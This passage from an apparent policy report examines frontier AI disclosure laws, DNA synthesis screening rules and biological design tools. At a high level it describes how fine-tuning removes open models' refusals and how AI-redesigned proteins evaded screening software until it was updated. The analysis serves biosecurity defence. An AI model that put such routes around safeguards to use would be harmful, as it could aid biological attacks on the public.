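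| The model contributed to an attack that killed three people | A report within 10 days | Unclear | Unclear |
| The model contributed to an attack that killed 60 people | A report within 10 days | A report within 15 days | A report within 72 hours |

The entries for three deaths are unclear because the states require a report of harm from a "catastrophic risk", which they define by a much larger toll. Both states also require the developer to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

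California's lawmakers deliberately narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. This spares companies from reporting minor breaches, but it also means they don't have to report stolen model weights unless the theft leads to harm. For biology, this is the law's biggest weakness, because the authorities would want to know about a theft before an attack. It would have been better to exempt minor breaches and keep a duty to report the theft of a dangerous model.

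### Why lawmakers chose disclosure

The best argument for disclosure is that nobody knows how to write a good fixed standard for biology yet. If a legislature had passed a limit based on the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025, the limit could soon have become as uninformative as Anthropic's warning level. The legislature would then have needed to choose another test without knowing much more about how scores relate to real attacks. Disclosure lets developers change their methods as they learn, and gives officials evidence for stricter rules later.

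A disclosure law is easier to pass than stricter rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state proposals failed, while more modest ones that resembled existing company practice became law. A disclosure law can also help a careful company, since its competitors can no longer save money by publishing nothing.

But these laws, which punish a company for breaking its promises, don't stop it from making weak ones. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, SB 53 does not prescribe particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. This gives company lawyers a reason to prefer vague frameworks. A prosecutor could easily show that a company had broken a numerical limit, such as xAI's rule that its model answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions, but would find it much harder to prove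 a failure to use the "holistic judgment" in OpenAI's framework.

The fines also matter less to a large company than the cost of a delay. A California fine of $1 million would be 0.05% of the example company's annual revenue, while the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $60 million. The EU's approach seems better overall because it lets the company choose its methods but requires it to justify them and to stop if the risk is unacceptable. However, this approach depends on officials who can recognise a bad justification.

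### Models and developers that the rules miss

Computing power is easy to measure before a model exists, but it is a crude guide to biological risk. The DNA model Evo 2, for example, was trained with less than a quarter of the computing power set as the EU's threshold, and far less than the states' thresholds. Even a larger version would probably fall outside these laws, because they cover general-purpose models rather than specialised ones. The Biden administration's revoked order had a separate, lower threshold for biological models, but neither the EU nor the three states with frontier laws has adopted one.

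Fixed thresholds will also cover more and more models that are no longer at the frontier. The EU code's drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the EU threshold within a few years. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports projections that about 30 models will pass the higher American threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Officials would then have to read many reports on ordinary models, and a smaller model trained with better methods could still escape review.

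In California and New York, a developer above the computing threshold but with revenue of $500 million or less has much lighter duties. It must report incidents, avoid false statements and publish a short report with details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but it need not publish a safety framework or a risk assessment. Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford the paperwork, but a poor measure of what its model can do, since a new company with rich investors may have few sales. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might need further laws.

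The rules also apply to open models, but a developer can publish the required reports and the weights on the same day, which leaves a regulator no time to act. The EU code goes furthest. It requires safeguards to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how the model is released. Users can usually remove an open model's trained refusals, so a developer that took this requirement seriously might have to keep a dangerous model's weights private. But the code's security rules don't apply to a model that is less capable than some model with public weights. This exemption makes sense because a thief could download the better model instead, but it also means that one careless release can reduce the security required of other developers.

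The state laws would also be hard to enforce against some foreign developers. Crowell & Moring reads the laws as covering any developer whose models people in those states can use, but an attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American office or assets.

### Audits in Illinois and enforcement in the EU

California's SB 53 gives officials few ways to check what companies tell them. An earlier version would have required audits starting in 2030, a delay meant to give auditors time to develop the necessary skills, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law does not require audits.

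Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The law takes effect in January 2027, but developers don't have to publish a framework or undergo annual audits until 2028. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. The fines are the same as those in New York's law.

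Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a move from making companies document their safety work to making them demonstrate that it operates as intended. An auditor could discover that a company had skipped a biology test or released a model before its safeguards were ready. But the audit covers compliance with the law and the company's own framework, not whether that framework is adequate, so a company that set its biological threshold far too high could pass every year. Companies also choose and pay their auditors, which gives an auditor who wants repeat business a reason to be lenient.

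The EU has stronger powers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Its power to fine these developers began on 2 August 2026, when the grace period ended, according to the compliance website GPAI Safeguards. Their legal duties had begun a year earlier.

Staffing may limit what the AI Office can do with these powers. When the code came out in July 2025, its chairs called for 100 people in the office's safety unit and 200 to implement the Act as a whole. They praised the existing staff but warned that constant deadlines left nobody free to follow the latest developments in AI. Companies submit their full Model Reports in confidence, so outsiders cannot easily judge how well the office examines claims about biology.

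### The missing federal law

By December 2026 the United States still had no general federal statute on frontier AI. The closest was a draft, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released on 4 June. It would require reports and outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. It would also block state AI laws for three years, which FGS Global considered its most consequential provision in its *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026).

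On 12 June the federal government acted without a new law, using export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5. In practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. The government's concern was cybersecurity, not biology. The Institute for Law & AI called the result a de facto licensing regime and argued that it made federal legislation urgent. Such a regime can stop a dangerous model quickly, but developers do not know in advance what they have to prove, and officials could treat two similar companies differently.

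Two days earlier, Anthropic had published its own proposal, which argued that it was time to go "beyond transparency" to binding regulation, as Quartz (2026) reported. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed duties for companies that train models using more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover well-funded companies with few sales. These companies would have to assess four risks, including biological weapons, and the theft of a model's weights would be a reportable incident even if nobody had been hurt.

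Within six months of the law's passage, each company would have to hire an independent evaluator with access to the company's best models and unredacted reports. The evaluator would publish a review and say whether it disagreed with the company's conclusions. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggested that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. It acknowledged that the field of independent evaluators is not yet mature, which is a particular problem in biology.

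Anthropic also wanted a way to block dangerous models but offered only options for doing so. An agency might be able to fine a company or ban its next release if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. One suggested limit would prevent the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

President Trump wanted Congress to override state AI rules, while Anthropic said Congress should leave them alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes OpenAI's rival plan, published on 2 June, which would write the state laws into federal law. This would be easier for companies that already comply with those laws, but it would also carry over some of the laws' gaps. Anthropic's proposal goes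 further, though it too resembles what the company already does. Anthropic's policy relies on regular risk reports with some external review, so rivals that work differently would have more to change.

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that no existing law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to "adequately address the risks". This is a fair description of the state laws, but it is less fair to the EU, where a company must reduce its model's systemic risks and regulators can intervene, and to Anthropic's proposal, which could let an agency stop a model whose safeguards were inadequate. However, Anthropic listed that power only as a possibility, so Congress could adopt all of its firm recommendations without it. The company in the example would then have to let an outside evaluator examine its finding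 about novices, but it could still release the model even if the evaluator concluded that it was too dangerous.

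## Screening orders for synthetic DNA, and the problem of AI design tools

A dangerous design can do harm only after someone turns it into physical DNA or RNA, which laboratories often order from suppliers. AI policy therefore came to include these suppliers, even though they do not make AI. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI commissioned rules for them, and the White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) described screening as "an effective, targeted measure" against AI-enabled misuse of biotechnology.

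Synthesis screening still works when someone has removed a model's safeguards or downloaded its weights. In the formula from the first section, it lowers *m*, the chance of obtaining the materials.

Concern about the misuse of synthetic DNA is older than modern AI. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that scientists in New York State built a working poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, partly as a warning. Four years later a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to order a piece of the smallpox genome to a house in London. The piece contained 78 of the genome's about 185,000 units, and scientists had helped make sure it was harmless. But no supplier had stopped the order, and the story embarrassed the industry. In 2009 five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members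 agree to follow a common screening protocol.

### How a supplier checks an order

The supplier's software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known genes to find "sequences of concern", which are stretches that help make an organism or toxin dangerous. Under a common rule called "best match", the software flags an order if the closest match in the databases comes from a regulated pathogen. US guidance from 2010 had suppliers check stretches of 200 nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA. The 2023 version reduced this to 50, because customers can join short pieces together.

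Deciding which sequences belong on the list is hard. A 2004 US law against making smallpox covered any virus with at least 85% of the smallpox virus's gene sequence, which arguably included the virus in the smallpox vaccine. The White House's April 2024 draft definition covered any sequence found only in a regulated agent, but by September it had been narrowed to genes known to contribute to disease or toxicity. The narrower definition causes fewer false alarms, but it requires knowing what each gene does, and biologists often don't know.

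The supplier also checks the customer. According to guidance from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the customer should belong to a legitimate institution and have a real need for synthetic DNA, and the institution should have a relevant purpose. Warning signs include odd payment or shipping arrangements and a stated use that does not fit the customer's job.

If either check raises a doubt, an employee asks the customer about the work, and may then refuse the order or report it to the authorities. This human review is the expensive part of screening, since experts' time costs the same however cheap DNA becomes. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed replacing it with an automated comparison against a preselected list of worrying sequences, which they would keep updating. Critics said this would miss too much, and the companies withdrew the proposal within months.

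Finally, the supplier keeps a record of its orders. If a dangerous order gets through, investigators can trace it, and they may also notice a pattern in orders that looked harmless individually.

For years, screening DNA orders was voluntary in the United States, apart from separate laws on regulated pathogens and exports. Many suppliers screened anyway, but the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) pointed out that those that didn't could avoid the cost and undercut those that did.

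Suppliers that screened orders could still miss dangerous ones. Epstein and colleagues describe a 2024 test in which 36 of 38 companies were willing to supply DNA from which someone could have rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus. Twelve of the 36 belonged to the consortium. The consortium replied that its members had followed the procedures and that the test was misleading, because the companies knew the orders were connected with well-known laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Both sides may be right, since the companies could have followed the rules of the time and those rules could still have let the DNA through.

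### From the 2024 framework to the national policy

The 2024 framework was a condition of federal research funding rather than a law. Anyone with federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that followed it. The same applied to benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. Suppliers attested to their own compliance, either on their website or on request.

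*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* sets out the planned timetable. From 26 April 2025, suppliers would check sequences of 200 nucleotides or more against lists of regulated agents. From 13 October 2026, they would check stretches of 50 nucleotides, screen for dangerous sequences from organisms not on the lists, and look for short pieces that could be joined into a longer sequence.

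President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, nine days after the framework's first stage was due to begin. The order gave the White House science office 90 days to "revise or replace" the framework. The clause, quoted in Rutgers' *Federal Framework for Screening the Synthesis of Nucleic Acids*, asked for "a commonsense approach" and screening that officials could verify. The order also called for a strategy by November 2025 to extend screening to research without federal funding.

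The administration missed both deadlines, and in June 2026 Epstein and colleagues could still find neither document. The White House issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026, 18 months after the order.

The policy is much stricter than the framework it replaced. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a commentary from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), explains the main requirements. Federally funded life scientists may buy synthetic DNA only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". These suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that NIST, the federal standards agency, has verified. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years, compared with three under the framework.

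NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers' screening by trying to get orders past it. A benchtop synthesiser must run only jobs that verified software has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. This gives universities a strong reason to control purchases centrally.

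Several scientists welcomed the policy but doubted parts of it, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, thought the move from voluntary to verified screening was real progress, but was unsure whether NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly. NTI notes that the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". If the money doesn't arrive, suppliers could be waiting for unwritten standards.

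Kevin Esvelt of MIT worried about pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides, which the policy does not require suppliers to screen. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed to the benchtop machines already in laboratories, because the policy covers new machines and only encourages manufacturers to buy back old ones. She also noted that people can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it from scratch.

The largest gap is among buyers with no federal money. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that federally funded bodies make up about three-quarters of US customers for synthetic DNA, though no official figures exist. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, put the US share of worldwide purchases at 30% to 40%. If the same proportion holds for purchases as for customers, the policy directly reaches

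0.75 × 30% to 0.75 × 40%, or about 23% to 30%,

of the world market. The true share may be lower, because Mehta and Hopkins list pharmaceutical companies among the main buyers, and much of their research is private. It may also be higher in practice, since a supplier that installs verified software for its federal customers may find it simplest to use it for everyone. But a supplier with only private customers has little reason to install it at all, and that is where someone trying to avoid scrutiny would be likely to go.

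### What the gap meant for suppliers and buyers

It was unclear which rules applied during the 18 months between the order and the policy. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* states that the 2024 framework remained in place until officials revised it, while Epstein and colleagues state that the order rescinded it. The notice to researchers on ASPR's page, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, did not settle the question, because it included only a statement that agencies would revise or replace the framework and that the new one would appear on that page.

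Academic researchers told Epstein and colleagues that they were unsure which rules to follow. Some thought the health department's voluntary 2023 recommendations still applied, while others thought the framework had replaced them before it disappeared.

Suppliers did not know what standard they would eventually have to meet, so it was hard to justify spending much on new software. In June 2025, *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (Mackelprang, 2025), written on behalf of an engineering biology consortium, proposed requiring suppliers to pass an outside assessment by January 2026. That date passed with no federal requirement in place. In July 2026, Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron, one of the first companies to screen orders, still attested on its website that it complied with the framework "according to the October 2023 Executive Order 14110", which President Trump had revoked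 a year and a half earlier.

In the meantime, the consortium's members continued to screen orders under the protocol it had updated in September 2024. Suppliers that did not screen benefited from the gap, since they kept their cost advantage and faced no new pressure from federally funded customers.

It is harder to say how long the change of policy delayed the screening requirements. The old timetable would have brought in the 50-nucleotide standard in October 2026, and the new one takes full effect in October 2027. On paper, the change delays the stricter standard by a year and the basic duty to buy from a supplier that screens by about two and a half years. But the old timetable might have slipped too. Epstein and colleagues found that NIST and the Department of Homeland Security had not produced the specifications and tests required by the Biden order by the time it was revoked. Without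 them, buyers would have had to take the supplier's word about its screening. If NIST gets the money it needs, the later policy could well be more useful than the earlier one would have been.

### Rules in Britain, Europe and Congress

Other governments have chosen different ways to get suppliers to screen:

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Whom it covers | What gives it force |
|---|---|---|---|
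| US national policy | Phasing in until October 2027 | Federally funded life scientists and their suppliers | Loss of research money |
| US Senate bill S. 3741 | Introduced January 2026 | Everyone selling synthetic DNA, RNA or synthesisers in the United States | Rules from the Commerce Department |
| UK guidance | Published October 2024 | All suppliers and users in the UK | Nothing, as it is voluntary |
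| EU Biotech Act | Proposed December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 | All businesses that sell or make synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | National audits, and penalties of up to 5% of worldwide revenue |
| New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill | Stalled over its provisions on genetic modification | Private as well as public bodies | Rules from a regulator |

DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024) sets "baseline expectations" for everyone who supplies, uses or passes on synthetic DNA. It places more responsibility on buyers than most rules do. Buyers should tell the supplier when an order contains a sequence of concern, assess the risks of any harmful material and keep records for three years. Suppliers should ask regular customers to update their details every 18 months. These practices are sensible, but the guidance sets no penalty for companies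 that ignore them.

The EU's proposal is the broadest of the measures near adoption. It covers private buyers and does not depend on research grants, and its maximum penalty is higher than the 3% that the AI Act sets for developers of general-purpose models. Member states would do the auditing, so its quality could vary between countries, and a supplier might prefer those with more relaxed audits.

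China has no national screening rule, though large Chinese suppliers such as BGI belong to the industry consortium. Mehta and Hopkins argue that American rules can reach such companies without a treaty, because foreign suppliers must meet American standards to sell to federally funded customers. They estimate that a rule for the entire US market could reduce the risk from roughly half of the world's orders. That seems reasonable for large exporters, but the rule would not affect a small supplier that sells only in its own country.

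Congress has discussed screening for years without making it compulsory. Mehta and Hopkins count 18 federal actions between 2022 and early 2026, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. Their list is good evidence of interest, but it includes letters, strategies and reports as well as bills. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) traces the current effort to the Securing Gene Synthesis Act of 2023 and a later letter to the White House from five Republicans and five Democrats.

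Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the main bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741). It would require the Commerce Department to list dangerous sequences, with special attention to those that could create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. Both bills will lapse before the next Congress begins in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two early in that Congress.

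States have also tried to promote screening. A 2021 Maryland bill would have fined uncertified suppliers up to $1,000 a day, but its sponsors withdrew it after a technology trade group objected that a patchwork of state laws would be worse than a federal rule. Since 2022, California has required its state university system to write purchasing guidance that favours suppliers with safeguards. Lawmakers in New York and California have since proposed broader requirements.

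### The open letter of June 2026

On 4 June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking legislators to make screening mandatory. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), published by FAI, a think tank that helped to organise the letter, gives the text and the signatories. Others who signed include many university biologists and the chief executive of Twist Bioscience, a large DNA supplier. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote a book sceptical of many claims about AI, also signed, which suggests that people can support screening without agreeing about how dangerous AI is.

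The letter calls the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and argues that the case for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". The signatories want suppliers and makers of synthesis machines to check both sequences and customers. They also want suppliers to keep sales records, partly because knowing that investigators can trace orders may deter misuse. They ask Congress to act in the current session and suggest that states also consider rules based on federal and industry guidelines.

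Supporting the proposed laws was easy for the AI companies, because the duties would fall on DNA suppliers and their customers. That doesn't make the letter wrong, and the suppliers who signed it would bear the cost themselves. But large suppliers already screen, so a mandate would also remove the price advantage of competitors that don't. Mehta and Hopkins warn that such rules can entrench the biggest companies, and suggest that a competitive market in screening services would help smaller ones comply.

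Opposition to mandatory screening is less organised than support for it, but Epstein and colleagues describe a school of thought that regards the requirements as "largely performative". On this view, institutions already oversee people who work in funded laboratories, and a determined attacker has other ways to get a pathogen. Other objections are that false alarms delay legitimate work, and that customers may not want suppliers to store their orders for years or share them with the authorities, because an order can reveal what a company is developing.

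The first objection holds for most customers, since few people who order DNA for a university laboratory are dangerous. But oversight of funded laboratories does little to stop someone who has no laboratory or grant. That other routes exist is a better argument against relying on screening alone than against having it. Gronvall roughly agrees. She regards screening as necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help whatever the source of an outbreak.

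### AI-redesigned proteins and screening software

Best-match screening relies on the assumption that a dangerous sequence will resemble one biologists already know. AI design tools weaken this assumption because they can generate a protein with a different sequence that may still do the same job. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* a test of how much this matters.

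Unusually, the team included DNA suppliers, makers of screening software and a biosecurity non-profit, so the people who found the weakness could also fix it. They used AI tools to redesign proteins of concern and ran the resulting sequences through several screening programs. Some programs failed to flag many of them. The developers then updated their software, and Epstein and colleagues report that it flagged all but 3% of the malicious sequences in a second attempt.

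The 3% miss rate comes from work done entirely on computers, which did not establish how many of the redesigned proteins would be harmful if made. Many redesigned proteins don't work, and an attacker would have to make and test them to find out which ones do. At that miss rate, screening would flag about 32 of every 33 attempts to buy one. Those flags are useful only if someone follows them up and keeps a record, which is why the customer check matters as much as the software.

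The repair also helps only where suppliers screen orders and install it, and it was a response to the design tools of 2025, which have since improved. NTI wants the law to let NIST test screening software against AI-designed sequences. Mehta and Hopkins favour standards based on what a sequence can do rather than on whether it resembles an entry in a list. Such standards would be harder to evade, but predicting what an unfamiliar protein does is often an unsolved problem.

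Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds much work on screening, calls the November policy a big step in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026). But it reports that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate without further updates, and that checking only gene-length orders is no longer enough because methods for joining shorter pieces have improved. It expects new software and checks on shorter pieces to help. It also accepts that screening could become less reliable than it had hoped, in which case it would move its funding elsewhere.

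By 2030, Monrad and colleagues want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to spot dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want to keep attackers from finding out which suppliers are lax, since an attacker who knew could order from those suppliers and avoid the rest. This secrecy is hard to reconcile with certification, because researchers need to know which suppliers they may use. They add that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full time on securing benchtop synthesisers.

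### Why design tools escaped the rules of 2025

One response to the risk that AI-designed sequences might weaken screening is to control the tools that produce them, but few measures in 2025 did so. The EU and state laws don't cover most biological design tools, which fall below the laws' computing thresholds. University groups, which build many of the tools, have no sales that would meet a revenue threshold and no company safety framework to follow.

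Tool makers would also struggle to copy the chatbot companies' methods. Trained refusals make little sense for most design tools, as the first section explained, and many tools are built by small research teams that may have moved to another project by the time somebody finds a problem.

In July 2026 the White House issued a policy on high-risk life-science research. According to the Congressional Research Service, it applies when researchers plan to make or alter a dangerous agent that resulted from computational work. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including building models that could design new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country or body of concern. The government therefore applies controls to design tools at the same point as to DNA orders, when a design becomes physical.

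Some bills would encourage the development of such tools. One, S. 4069, would have NIST set standards to make certain biological datasets ready for use in AI models. Another, S. 3952, includes provisions against the unintended use of AI to develop biological and other threats. These aims are compatible because data standards could also mark the small part of the data that developers should leave out of open models.

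### Training data, managed access and "if-then" plans

*Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biosecurity (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), treats biological data, biological AI tools and DNA screening separately, with recommendations for each. This division is helpful because each can fail independently of the others.

The earliest control a developer can apply is to leave the most dangerous pathogens out of a model's training data. The training data for the DNA model Evo 2, for example, excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants. The resulting gap in a model's knowledge remains after its weights are public, whereas trained refusals are easy to remove. But much of the missing data is in public databases, so someone with enough skill could train the model further on it. Exclusion also makes the model less useful to people who design vaccines against those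 viruses.

A stronger version would restrict the data itself to approved researchers. This can't do much about data that people have already copied, so it makes more sense for new experimental results, particularly measurements of how changes to a virus affect its ability to spread or cause disease. Few laboratories produce such data, so a rule would affect relatively few people, but those people are often preparing for the next outbreak.

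With managed access, the developer keeps the tool on its own computers and decides who may use it. The developer can then log requests, check outputs and withdraw access. OpenAI offers its life-science model this way. A university group would need money and staff to vet applicants and keep a service running for years, which research grants rarely cover, so a funder or public body would probably have to provide the service. Managed access works only while outsiders cannot rebuild the tool. The UK AI Security Institute has begun to test whether AI coding agents can rebuild such tools from a published paper.

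In December 2026 the research organisation RAND proposed an "if-then" plan, under which a restriction agreed beforehand takes effect if tests show that a tool has a certain dangerous ability. The plan resembles the capability thresholds in company frameworks. It suits a field in which most tools are harmless and nobody is sure which will become dangerous, because scientists can keep working without restrictions that may never be necessary and officials do not have to invent a response in a crisis.

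It is hard to determine which tools need restricting, because someone has to test them, and the most convincing test of a dangerous design is to make it, which nobody should do. Computer predictions and harmless stand-ins are safer but leave more doubt. If a tool's weights will be public, the test has to come before release, because restricting the tool afterward is too late. That would be a new step for academic groups that are used to publishing a paper, its code and its weights together.

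### The scientists' case against restriction

Many biologists think that restrictions on design tools would do more harm than good. They argue that the tools already help to design medicines, vaccines and enzymes, and that these benefits are easier to demonstrate than the danger. A design is also only a prediction. The Congressional Research Service points out that someone has to make and test an AI-generated sequence to learn whether it has any use, and that it may pose no risk.

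Openly published models have scientific value because other groups can check them, correct their errors and adapt them to diseases that no company finds profitable. Researchers at small universities or in poorer countries can use them without asking an American company for permission. Restricting a tool might mainly affect honest users, because a skilled attacker could use an older copy.

In 2024 a large group of protein designers signed voluntary commitments based on this reasoning. They said the benefits of AI in their field far outweighed the potential for harm, and promised to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. One signatory, David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design, also signed the June 2026 letter. He has consistently favored leaving the design tools open and checking what people try to make with them.

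This is a good case against broad restrictions, but it depends on reliable screening. In late 2026, screening was still voluntary for private buyers in the United States, screening software needed repeated updates to recognise AI-designed sequences, and many benchtop machines had no required checks. Scientists who want open tools therefore have especially strong reason to want strict screening.

The case is also weaker for the small number of tools trained on dangerous human viruses. Leaving such data out of an open model, or offering the full version only to vetted users, would not affect someone designing an enzyme for laundry detergent, but it would inconvenience virologists, some of whom could fairly complain if approval took months. But a developer that starts with restricted access can widen it later.

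## Choosing which studies of AI and biology to fund

Thresholds, release decisions and disclosure laws all depend on evidence from studies that need funding. A small group of funders paid for some of the most prominent studies of 2025, including the Virology Capabilities Test and the Active Site trial. Some of the money came from the companies whose models the researchers were testing. How the funders chose studies matters because they decided which questions got answered.

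### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund started on 25 October 2023 with just over $10 million. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founders of the Frontier Model Forum, paid into it, as did the McGovern and Packard foundations, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the investor Jaan Tallinn. According to the Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023), the institute's Meridian Prime arm would run the fund and draw on the companies' technical expertise.

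In April 2024 the AI Safety Fund gave its first grants to researchers it had approached, rather than holding an open competition. The grants could fund only studies of general-purpose models already in use, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. This rule excluded studies that looked only at biological design tools.

The early grants produced two biology tests, which the Forum described in June 2025 in *Latest from the FMF*. One was SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. The other, from the consulting firm Nemesys Insights, was a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats.

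Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) explain how the bacterial test began in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*. They divided an attack into 117 tasks, collected 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask, and kept 1,361 after removing duplicates and questions that were unclear, easy to answer without AI or not specific to biology. They grouped the questions by task because a total score can be misleading. A model that answers only a quarter of all questions might still be dangerous if that quarter covers everything someone needs for one important task.

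The AI Safety Fund opened its next round to all applicants on 18 November 2024, with a deadline of 20 January 2025. In its *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity, the fund suggested six topics and welcomed others, and this time researchers could also study design tools. It planned to support a total of 8 to 10 projects across this call and a second AI Safety Fund *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity, at $350,000 to $600,000 each. No project could last more than a year.

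The fund received more than 100 proposals for this round, which also included calls on AI agents and synthetic content. On 11 December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 winners, who had received just over $5 million between them, or about $455,000 each. The announcement gives little more than each project's title, so the matches below are partly guesswork:

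| Biosecurity topic in the 2024 call | Closest grant announced in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Whether language models help people hide dangerous work from oversight | SecureBio, on AI agents carrying out tasks that could enable large-scale harm |
| Whether language models make design tools more dangerous | None clearly. The California Institute of Technology's project detects proteins that mimic known threats |
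| Whether language models can assist with harmful research | FutureHouse, on benchmarks for AI-driven experimental design |
| Whether language models help people get around controls on pathogens | None |
| Removing hazardous knowledge from a model | None |
| Making open models hard to retrain for harm | None clearly. FAR.AI's project compares safety with attackers' abilities in language models generally |

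A fourth biology grant went to Faculty AI for automated red-teaming, which could cover several of the topics. Of the other seven grants, three were for cybersecurity, three were for overseeing AI agents, and one, to FAR.AI, could apply to several fields. Biology received more grants than any other subject, but only four of the 11. If those four were of average size, they totaled about $1.8 million.

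Four of the six suggested topics were about measuring a danger, and two were about reducing it by changing the model. No grant clearly went to either of those two, although a developer that publishes its model's weights has few other ways to limit misuse. Perhaps nobody submitted a good proposal, or the reviewers knew that someone else was already funding this work. The announcement does not break down the rejected proposals by topic, so outsiders can't tell why.

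### Money from outside the fund

The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio announced the Active Site trial in June 2025, two weeks before it began. Hong and colleagues also thank the Packard Foundation, one of the fund's donors, for a separate grant that supported the trial.

The fund's open competition could not have covered the full cost of the trial. A researcher who helped to run the trial wrote for METR that it cost $1.9 million and needed four people working full-time for more than a year. The cost was over three times the fund's largest grant, and the work took longer than the fund allowed for a project. Whatever its reviewers preferred, the fund's rules therefore favoured benchmarks and small studies.

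Philanthropies also paid for work on AI agents. The *ABC-Bench* team thanks Sentinel Bio, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and other unnamed organisations. Sentinel Bio helped pay for the largest laboratory trial of novices, a test of AI agents, and much of the work on DNA screening. Without its money, the evidence would have depended more heavily on AI companies.

The UK AI Security Institute does much of its biology testing itself, but it also gives grants. Its Systemic Safety Grants programme had £8.5 million, including £4 million for about 20 projects in the first phase, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. That is about £200,000 per project (roughly $250,000), a little over half the average grant from the AI Safety Fund. The programme covered the effects of AI on society in general, so it is weak evidence that Britain decided to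 put biology first.

### What a trial costs compared with a benchmark

The METR post compares the trial with two benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, a broader test of biology research skills:

| Study | Cost | Number that $10 million would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | About $0.4 million | 25 |
| Active Site trial | $1.9 million | 5 |
| LAB-Bench | $2.9 million | 3 |

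The trial cost nearly five times as much as the virology test but only about two-thirds as much as LAB-Bench, so laboratory trials are not always the more expensive option. METR's author thinks the real shortage is of people who can run them, especially good operations staff. The author helped run the trial and wants to see more of them, so has an interest in making this argument, but the costs support it. If the argument is right, a funder might do more good by supporting a permanent team for several years than by paying for one project at a time.

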